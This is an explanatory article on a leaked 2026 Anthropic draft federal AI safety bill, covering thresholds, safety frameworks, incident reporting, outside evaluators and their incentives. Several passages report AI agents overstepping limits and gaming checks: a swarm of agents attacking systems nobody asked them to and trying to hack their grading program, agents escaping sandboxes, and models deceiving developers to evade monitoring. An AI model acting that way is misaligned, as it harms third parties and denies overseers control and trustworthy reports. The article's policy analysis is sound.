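# Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill: what it proposed and what the company said it would change

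## What is Anthropic's draft bill, and how did it become public?

Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill is the company's proposal for a United States law on the most powerful AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the text to a few congressional offices in the autumn of 2026, and the news outlet Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would require the largest AI developers to have outside evaluators assess their models for catastrophic risk, let the Department of Commerce ask a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and override several state laws on the same subject. AI safety advocates attacked the proposal as too weak, and within days Anthropic promised to revise parts of it.

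The draft has no legal force. Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, and Anthropic's text was a suggestion to Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated policy ideas that Anthropic had published in June into legislative language for "a small number of congressional offices" already working on the subject. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's statement at length and disputes most of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Anthropic's later statements do not indicate that a member of Congress has introduced the text. On 30 November, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still offering only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

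### Frontier models and discussion drafts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually use a proxy, the amount of arithmetic done to train the model. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and other substantial modification as well as the original training run. Anthropic's proposals set it at 10²⁵, ten times lower. Anthropic has noted that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a test of what a model can do might have to replace or supplement the computing threshold.

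A discussion draft is the text of a possible bill that no one has introduced yet. According to LawAI, a legal research group, its purpose is to start a conversation and draw feedback from the people the law would affect. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and four more members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July the same six introduced the part about oversight of frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill, H.R. 9925, is pending before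 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the *FRONTIER Act* page on LegiScan, a legislation-tracking service.

Anthropic shared its draft privately with offices, and it became public because someone gave a copy to the press. Obernolte and Trahan, by contrast, put their names to their text and asked the public for comments. People disagree about how far a draft like Anthropic's commits the company. Cimino said it left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that people in Washington take a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for, and he worried that this one would become a template or an anchor for whatever Congress did next.

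The history of the House bill gives some support to his worry, since language that was only up for discussion in early June was before a committee by the end of July. It also slightly supports Cimino's position, since Obernolte and Trahan introduced only one part of their 269-page discussion draft, which shows that such a draft can change a good deal before it becomes a bill.

### Why the rules came from the states

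Both Congress and the state legislatures can make laws for American companies. Federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more of companies than Congress does, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. If Congress passes nothing, states can legislate as they see fit, which is more or less what happened with the safety of frontier models.

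By the middle of 2026 Congress had passed no general safety law for these models. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and President Trump was urging Congress to override the states' rules, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). It was hard to win Democrats' support for a law that only removed state rules. LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Trahan agreed. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had helped persuade her. Her draft would still have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought her considerable criticism.

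In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) lists three state laws on frontier AI among those the draft would preempt: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 makes large developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their published safety frameworks, with monetary penalties if they fail to meet them. Anthropic singled out this provision when it endorsed the bill. The RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose how they evaluate and manage catastrophic risks.

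The California statute also supplied a definition of catastrophic risk that recurs throughout the debate. According to the text reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino says Anthropic took the threshold in its draft directly from California law.

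### The Advanced AI Framework

The ideas behind Anthropic's draft bill come from the Advanced AI Framework, a policy paper the company wrote mainly for the federal government (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic released it on 10 June 2026, six days after Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft. The company had previously supported state laws that mainly required disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter summary, it argued that disclosure was no longer enough because capabilities were rising too fast. As an example, it cited its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

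The framework would apply to companies that train models above the 10²⁵ threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three.

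The bill would also require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a system card when it released a markedly more capable model, and issue a report on its overall risks at least every six months. The developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a government agency. Such incidents would include theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

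The framework goes furthest beyond the disclosure rules of California and New York in requiring outside testing. Within six months of the law taking effect, each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Anthropic admitted that a mature profession of evaluators does not yet exist. It also foresaw that developers might shop around for a lenient one, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best at random.

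Anthropic listed options for a power to block models but did not settle on one approach. An agency would look for specific failures: missing reports, an evaluator who lacked independence, skill, time or access, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards running. It could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Anthropic also worried about overreach, so it listed possible restraints on the agency. The law could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary orders for emergencies. It could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

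State law would stay in force unless Congress enacted a rigorous federal regime, one that met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wrote, Congress should preempt only the particular functions it had chosen to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts should resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states. Compliance with the federal rules would not shield a company from liability under state law. (A second part of the framework, on making society harder to harm, covers matters such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and replacing old software in critical infrastructure.)

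To turn the framework into a bill, Anthropic had to choose among options it had left open in June, and much of the October dispute was about those choices. The framework had also given critics a way to judge the draft, because it treated preemption as acceptable only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz flatly denied that the draft contained one.

### From the framework to the leak

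Anthropic's public position changed between June and October as the subject became more urgent. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

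Anthropic still pitched a bill built on the older ideas. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Luis Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft was last edited on 29 September, more than two weeks after the essay came out. Cimino said the pacing proposals were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to put them into policy language. That is a fair explanation for leaving them out, but it does not explain why the draft also lacked things that Anthropic had recommended in June. For example, the framework called for standards for evaluators, and Hashim reports that the draft has none.

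At the same time, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing an AI safety bill separate from Anthropic's. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to sources, the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

Politico based its story on three people with knowledge of Anthropic's efforts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), published the same day. That Friday, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Early coverage focused on how severe a danger would have to be before the government could block a model. Advocates who read the text over the weekend were more critical than the headlines. Nathan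 Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that it made him "viscerally angry". By 20 October, coverage had turned to Anthropic's retreat, and Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

The main dates run as follows.

- 10 June 2026: Anthropic publishes the Advanced AI Framework.
- 23 July: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act.
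- By 12 September: Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, which Louis Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, presents in French on that day.
- 16 October: Politico publishes the draft, and Anthropic confirms that it has been circulating it.
- About 18 October: Cimino answers the critics and says that Anthropic will update the language on preemption.
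- 30 November: Amodei publishes a second essay, with five principles for legislation, and reveals a delay in training, as Avery Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports.
- About 6 December: Amodei defends Anthropic's record in a post on X and concedes mistakes in its handling of the draft. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that dates the post to 7 December, prints it in translation.

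Hashim links to a full copy of the leaked draft and quotes from it, notably on how a court should treat a request to stop a model. Those quotations are the strongest evidence of what the draft contains. Most other public descriptions of its clauses are paraphrases by journalists and advocates, and the figures in the Reuters story come from Politico's report. Anthropic's intentions are easier to establish because the company has stated them publicly in the framework, Cimino's statement and Amodei's essays. But an intention stated in an essay may not appear in the bill, and the leaked text is the only version of the draft to have reached the press.

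## Whom would the bill cover, and what would it require of them?

Anthropic's draft would apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models. Each would have to write a safety framework, issue a transparency report on every new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays this list from Politico's story on the leak. Outside evaluators would check the companies' work.

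Journalists wrote far more about the power to block a model than about these everyday duties. Their accounts leave out the draft's size thresholds, its deadline for a developer to report an incident, and its fines. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, from June, is the closest statement of what the company wanted on these points. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework. The draft left out some of those proposals, such as standards for evaluators, so the framework is a fairly good guide to the bill's subjects but less reliable on its exact terms.

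### Covered developers and covered models

Under Anthropic's framework, the law would cover a company only if it met the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations and either had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered models are those capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. It is unknown whether the draft uses the same numbers.

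By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above Anthropic's computing threshold and well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶.

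Suppose two companies each train such a model. One earns $600 million a year from AI, so the framework's rules would apply to it. The other earns $100 million and spends $400 million on research, so it would be exempt, although its model is just as capable. If the exempt company then raised enough money from investors to spend $1.1 billion on research the next year, the rules would apply to it even if its revenue hadn't grown. A company whose largest model had 100 billion parameters and was trained on the same text would be exempt however much it earned, because the training would take only 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

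The thresholds would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The financial test spares smaller firms the cost of regular reports and outside evaluators. But a model's danger does not depend on its owner's finances, and the exempt company in the example could release the same model with none of these duties. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft also had a revenue threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It is unknown whether the draft gives Commerce that job.

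The framework does not specify whether a company has "developed" a model if it downloaded the model from another firm and did only the last small part of the training. It refers only to the operations a model requires, while the FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's standing account of how it judges and limits risk. Under Anthropic's proposal, each company would use its framework to identify the models covered, explain how it tests for each of the four dangers, and describe the protections it relies on. The company would also name the corporate officer mainly responsible for carrying out the framework and explain how it may change the framework. Every year it would certify to the agency that it had followed the framework. Because each company would largely decide what to promise,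 a developer with a lax framework could honestly certify that it had complied. Anthropic acknowledged that self-assessment is not enough, so it also proposed outside evaluation.

A system card describes how a company tested a single model, what the model can do, how it behaves, and whether its release changes the company's earlier assessment of risk. The framework would require one for a markedly more capable model, or for a model of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. Without the second requirement, a company could weaken the safeguards on a model of existing capability and publish nothing about it. The draft's "transparency reports" sound like system cards, but it is unknown exactly when a company would have to publish one.

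The framework's risk report, due every six months, covers the company's models as a group. In it, the company would describe how it thinks a model could contribute to a catastrophe, compare those scenarios with what its models can do, and assess the danger that remains after safeguards. Under Anthropic's standard for the public version, readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion about the overall risk similar to that of someone with access to everything the company knows.

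That standard fits poorly with the framework's rule on redactions. Companies could remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or the model's security, as long as they noted what kind of material they had removed. But the best evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon may be too dangerous to publish. In such a case the public would depend on the evaluator, who would read the full report and give an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate.

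Politico's list of duties does not include a risk report every six months, and it is unknown whether the draft requires one. If it does not, the required documents would add little to existing state law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the laws of California, New York and Illinois already provide for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The draft would override some of these state disclosure rules. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino defended common federal standards for incident reporting and the public disclosure of tests.

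Whistleblowers are a check on what companies write about themselves. The framework would require developers to keep anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors to report serious safety risks or breaches of the rules. Developers could not retaliate against someone who went to the authorities in good faith, or use contracts to forbid such reports. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, so a federal law could add them.

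### Incident reports

The framework lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals a covered model's weights, or maliciously alters them without authorization;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

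Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would have 15 days to report an incident, starting when it discovered the incident or facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one had occurred, so it could not delay the deadline by putting off its investigation. The company would report to the agency, which would share the report with other parts of the federal government and the national laboratories. The report would be exempt from public records laws, so the public might never learn of the incident from it.

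Under the draft, the reports would go to Commerce, but the deadline is unknown. The framework's 15 days would be much longer than the 72 hours New York's RAISE Act allows. California's SB 53 varies the deadline with the severity of the incident, according to CSIS. The draft itself would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. Fifteen days seems especially long for reporting stolen weights, because a thief can copy and share them within hours.

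The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. In the summer of 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that their agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked or probed outside websites and platforms. None appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Politico reporting that Bot Mutiny summarizes. Under the framework's list of incidents, a developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers if the agent injured nobody and did not deceive the developer.

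The swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei described in September comes closer, because the agents also tried to hack the program grading them. A regulator might treat that attempt as deception to subvert the developer's controls, but would still have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. TechCrunch similarly complained that the risks in the draft were "a little bit far afield" from the hacking that had recently worried the industry.

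### Company security

Hashim attacked the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but found three improvements in it: good provisions on companies' security protocols, on handling failures of containment, and on handling the risks of automated AI research. He did not describe the clauses, and the other press accounts do not cover them, so their exact requirements are unknown. Only the security provisions have a detailed counterpart in the framework.

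Security rules are meant to keep people from stealing a model or tampering with it. A company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close customers' accounts, but only while the model runs on computers the company controls. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere and train it to stop refusing. Anthropic therefore did not count a model as safe if someone could steal or secretly copy it, however well it behaved in use.

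The bill would require a company to run a security program for its whole development environment: the model's weights, the computers that train and run it, outside partners' access, and the company's internal processes. The program would have to withstand attacks by outsiders and company staff, and its strength would depend on how much harm a breach could do. The company would describe the program in general terms in its public safety framework and give the agency detailed documents on request.

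Developers would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which people they hire or assign attack the company's own systems. These tests would cover the weights, the training infrastructure, secret training methods and threats from insiders. The agency would learn what kinds of weaknesses the testers had found and how far the company had got with fixing them. Evaluators and other outsiders with privileged access would need security to match, particularly if they worked with versions of a model with weakened safeguards.

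A separate provision concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. This can transfer some of the original's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. Anthropic wanted companies to monitor for unauthorized distillation and to have channels for reporting it to the agency and to each other. The provision has a safety purpose, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. It would also protect Anthropic's business, since a cheap copy can compete with the original.

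### Failures of containment

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Containment fails when an agent gets out, for example by reaching the open internet and entering other people's systems. By 2026 such failures were common enough that LawAI and a center at CSIS held a discussion about them. The danger is that a developer can no longer see or stop what its model is doing. Even a harmless escape is evidence that the barriers would not hold against a more capable model.

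The framework has no provision specifically on containment. Developers would test for loss of control and report their results, and the incident list would cover a loss of control that injured someone. If the draft has a specific procedure for escapes, as Hashim's remark suggests, then Anthropic added it between June and September. The most useful addition would be to require developers to report any escape, even if no one was hurt, which would close the gap that the summer's hacking cases exposed. It is unknown whether the draft does this, or whether it requires developers to stop the model until they find the cause.

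The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act also counts a model that evades the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk. The same definition includes a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Since the House bill already counts these failures as a risk, Hashim's praise for the draft must concern how the draft handles them.

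### Automated AI research

The remaining improvement concerns models that do the work of AI researchers. A company that uses its best model to design the next one may move faster than its staff can check the results, and a flaw in the first model could carry over into the next. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). It wanted developers to set up a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has since said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, as Hashim notes.

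The framework's definition of automated research covers work "in key domains", which could include automated biology as well as AI. A developer would have to test its models' ability to do this work, publish a summary of the results, and discuss the remaining risk in its six-monthly report. The framework doesn't limit how much research a developer may hand over to its models or set a level of automation at which the developer must slow down.

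It is unknown what the draft adds to this, but automated research is not one of the three dangers that could justify blocking a model. The Commerce Department would apparently have to wait to block a model until faster research had produced an imminent danger of another kind, such as a model that evades its developer's controls.

### Training, internal use and release

Some of the duties would apply before a model's release, which matters because a company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access. The framework's security rules would apply during training because they protect the training systems as well as the finished weights. A company's own safety framework would have to explain how the company makes decisions about development as well as release. Risk reports would include a model in internal use if it was substantially riskier than the models the company offered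 to outsiders. A system card would be due only when the company opened a model to general access, so a release to a few selected customers would not require one.

A developer could still use a powerful new model internally for months before publishing an assessment of it. If it published its risk report in January, finished training a much stronger model in February, and set that model to work on AI research, it would not have to publish an assessment of the model until July unless it released it sooner. It would have to report a critical incident in the meantime, and its evaluator might see the model earlier. But Anthropic did not propose that a company notify the agency before a large training run or get an outside assessment before using a model internally. It conceded only that reports might have to become more frequent if progress accelerated.

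According to TechSpot, the draft would bar every federal body other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This limit on the government is the only relevant passage of the draft that journalists have described. Anthropic evidently had all three stages in mind when it wrote the clause, but it is unknown whether the draft's duties for developers begin before release.

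### Penalties

Anthropic wanted the agency to be able to seek civil penalties from a company that failed to run the required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report an incident. The fines would increase with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. The law would also forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about evaluations, disclosures or compliance with a safety framework. Anthropic's framework contains no dollar amounts, and the draft's penalties are unknown.

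Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The maximum penalty for a full year would be $365 million, which is 73 percent of annual revenue for a company at Anthropic's $500 million threshold but only 0.7 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Fines set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this disparity, as long as the percentage was high enough to deter violations.

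These penalties would apply to a company that skipped a step or lied about it. The framework lists fines for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards only as one of several options for lawmakers. If Congress did not choose that option, a developer could publish an accurate report that its model was dangerous, release the model anyway, and owe no fine under the framework's basic rules.

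## Who would evaluate the models?

Under Anthropic's draft, private evaluators would examine the largest developers every 180 days, according to Rijo, who worked from the 37-page text. They would assess a company's practices as well as its models. They could not stop a model, but if they found an imminent danger they would report it to the Commerce Department, which could go to court. Mowshowitz argues that the evaluator would probably be the government's only way of seeing what happens inside the lab. The quality of the system would therefore depend heavily on who the evaluators were and what they stood to gain or lose.

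### Registration and self-certification

Stanciuc reports that an organization would have to register with Commerce before evaluating frontier models. Registration is a weaker requirement than licensing because it may only record who is doing the work, without testing their skills. According to Hashim, the draft sets no standards for evaluators and does not require a license, so they could certify themselves. Commerce would have no power to add standards later.

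The press accounts do not specify what evaluators would have to certify. Anthropic's June framework suggests it would mainly be their independence from AI developers. Under the framework's proposal, certifying this might mean disclosing who funds and pays them, what shares they own, which boards they sit on and where they have worked. The framework also raised the idea of cooling-off periods, which would make an evaluator's staff wait before taking certain new jobs, such as one at a lab they had just reviewed.

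In the framework, this certificate was a condition of qualifying as an evaluator or getting a license, so someone else would have had to decide whether the evaluator qualified. Under the draft, the evaluator's own certification seems to be enough. Independence also doesn't ensure competence. A small consultancy with no ties to any AI company and no biologists on staff could truthfully certify that it was independent but be unable to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

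### Choice, payment and access

The developer would choose its own evaluator and could pay it, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Politico, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. This would rule out a bonus for a favorable report or a refund after a harsh one, but would allow a flat fee of any size. TechCrunch wrote that it was unclear how the system would keep payments from influencing the evaluation.

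The rule Anthropic proposed in June would bar evaluators from having any financial interest in the developer. That plainly excludes an evaluator that owns the developer's shares, but it is less clear whether it excludes one that gets much of its income from the developer. The framework suggested ways to avoid that dependence, including government funding and a fund that the whole industry would pay into. The draft's payment rule allows each company to pay its own evaluator directly, which is simpler.

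Evaluators would have few clients. Rijo reports that the draft uses the framework's thresholds for computing and revenue, and only about five companies are likely to meet them. An evaluator that lost one of these companies would lose about a fifth of its possible clients.

Under the framework, a developer would have to give its evaluator access to the models and the risk report, along with unredacted system cards and "reasonable responses" to relevant questions, including questions about safeguards. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether the risk report contained enough information and whether its reasoning was sound. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and matters of national security, but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

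What counts as "reasonable" is open to dispute, however. A developer could answer every question about a model's test results but refuse to hand over its engineers' internal messages about them. The June House discussion draft went further and would have given licensed auditors full access to a lab's records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. It is unknown how much access Anthropic's draft guarantees.

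Unless another clause requires a check before release, a company evaluated every 180 days could launch a new model the week after its evaluators left, and the public could use it for more than five months before they returned.

### The 72-hour report

An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The enumerated risks are the three that could justify blocking a model: a biological weapon, a model that evades its developer's controls, and a cyberattack. Because the evaluator would report directly to Commerce, a developer could not keep such a finding to itself.

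The 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the assessment ends, so an evaluator could discover a serious problem weeks before it had to report it. If it discovered on 10 March that a model can evade its developer's controls, and completed the assessment on 30 April, it would have until 3 May to report, 54 days after the discovery. A conscientious evaluator would call Commerce at once, but the 72-hour rule would not require it to. A developer that expected a bad result might also end the engagement early, and then the assessment might never be completed and the 72 hours might never start. Starting the 72 hours at the discovery would fix both problems.

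The word "imminent" narrows the duty further. An evaluator might conclude that a model could not yet help an amateur make a biological weapon but that the next version, six months away, probably would. The evaluator could leave this very useful warning out of its report to Commerce without breaking the 72-hour rule.

### Bullock's objection

Charlie Bullock of LawAI made the main objection to this system within days of the leak. In a comment that Hashim quotes, he wrote that with no standards or licensing, auditors would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His objection applies even if evaluators are honest. One that asks fewer questions, needs less of the staff's time and finishes sooner is cheaper and more pleasant to work with, and the developer is free to hire it.

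An example with invented figures shows how strong the incentive could be. A developer is choosing between two registered evaluators that charge flat fees. The strict one has a 10 percent chance of finding something that delays the developer's next release, and the lenient one has a 1 percent chance. A delay would cost the developer $400 million in lost sales.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
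|---|---|---|
| Fee | $5 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a delay | 10% | 1% |
| Expected cost of delay | $40 million | $4 million |
| Expected total cost | $45 million | $5 million |

The strict evaluator costs $40 million more, of which $4 million is the higher fee and $36 million comes from the greater chance of an unfavorable result. The draft's payment rule doesn't change this calculation, because neither fee depends on the result.

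The strict evaluator may also prevent a disaster. Suppose it lowers the chance of one by 1 in 1,000, and the disaster would do $100 billion of harm. That reduction is worth $100 million to society, far more than the extra $40 million. But the company would not bear all the harm, partly because many victims could not prove in court that its model was responsible. If it expected to bear $20 billion, the reduction would be worth only $20 million to the company, and it would save money by hiring the lenient evaluator. The strict one would be the better choice for the company only if it expected to bear more than $40 billion.

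The evaluators face a similar calculation. With a review every 180 days, a client that stays for five years brings about ten contracts, worth $50 million at the strict evaluator's price. The draft forbids a developer from paying less for a harsh report, but the developer could still hire someone else for the next review, so the evaluator would risk losing future income.

Bullock's "inevitably" is too strong. A company that markets itself as careful may hire a demanding evaluator to protect its reputation, or because its leaders want to know the truth. Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees. But a company that hired a demanding evaluator would pay the extra $40 million while its rivals did not, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage. The least careful developers would gain the most from a lenient evaluator, even though their models most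 need strict evaluation.

### What might push the other way

Several provisions could make a lenient evaluator less attractive. The most direct is the duty to report an imminent danger, under which an evaluator that found such a danger and kept quiet would break the law. But an evaluator that never ran the difficult tests would have nothing to report, so the duty deters concealment much more than it deters lax testing. The draft also leaves the penalty amounts blank, according to Rijo, so the threat of a fine is hard to assess.

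If evaluators had to publish their reviews, as the framework proposed, researchers, journalists and rival evaluators could see which evaluators did shallow work. A developer would gain little public trust by hiring a firm known for approving everything. Publication works best when outsiders can check the reasoning, which is harder when a review has to leave out dangerous details.

Lawsuits might also push companies toward stricter evaluators. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino said the draft preserves the role of state common law on liability, the court-made rules under which people sue for harm. After a disaster, the victims' lawyers would surely ask why the company had picked the least demanding evaluator on the register. In the example, a greater chance of losing such a case raises the share of the harm that the company expects to bear, which makes a strict review more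 valuable to it. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it is a weak deterrent for a company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely.

The blocking power might give developers another reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, beyond the cost of a delay. Cimino said the aim was to let Commerce use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a court block a model. A developer whose evaluator had found nothing alarming would be in a stronger position in such a case. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned in September that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

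Anthropic's own framework contained stronger remedies. Random assignment, which it suggested particularly for high-stakes cases, would end the developer's choice of evaluator. A pooled fund would prevent any single developer from controlling an evaluator's income. Licensing, which the FRONTIER Act requires, would do less than either if developers could still pick their evaluators, because it would remove incompetent firms but let each developer choose the most lenient of the rest.

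### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested remedies of this kind for pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The state certified these auditors, so a form of licensing had not kept them honest.

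The researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat a sample of the measurements. Auditors in this group reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment supports Bullock's worry about competition among auditors but gives less support to licensing as the solution. Because it changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to check than catastrophic risk. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and catch a false reading, while two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A lenient auditor would therefore be harder to expose in AI, so the auditor's incentives matter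 more.

### The case for a light system

In its framework, Anthropic argued that policymakers could begin with lighter enforcement because frontier AI evaluation was a young field, then revisit that choice as models improved and the evaluation profession matured. It also expected the list of covered risks to need adjustment. Strict standards written in 2026 might make evaluators spend time on tests that no longer revealed much about the newest models. A demanding license could also leave too few qualified firms to do the work by the framework's six-month deadline.

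Others agree that the profession barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework. It found that most of what such a regime would need to work, including institutions to assess the models, had yet to be built, and that much of that work would fall to policymakers. On 28 September, the day before the last edit to Anthropic's draft, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observed that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had selected. It proposed a central body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence.

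The shortage of capable evaluators is a better reason to build up the profession than to let anyone join it. Scarcity might even protect quality for a while, since the few capable evaluators would have plenty of work and could risk losing a client. Self-certification would remove that protection, because a developer who found the capable firms too demanding could turn to an unqualified one. A temporary license would let evaluators start work quickly and let the government raise its requirements later.

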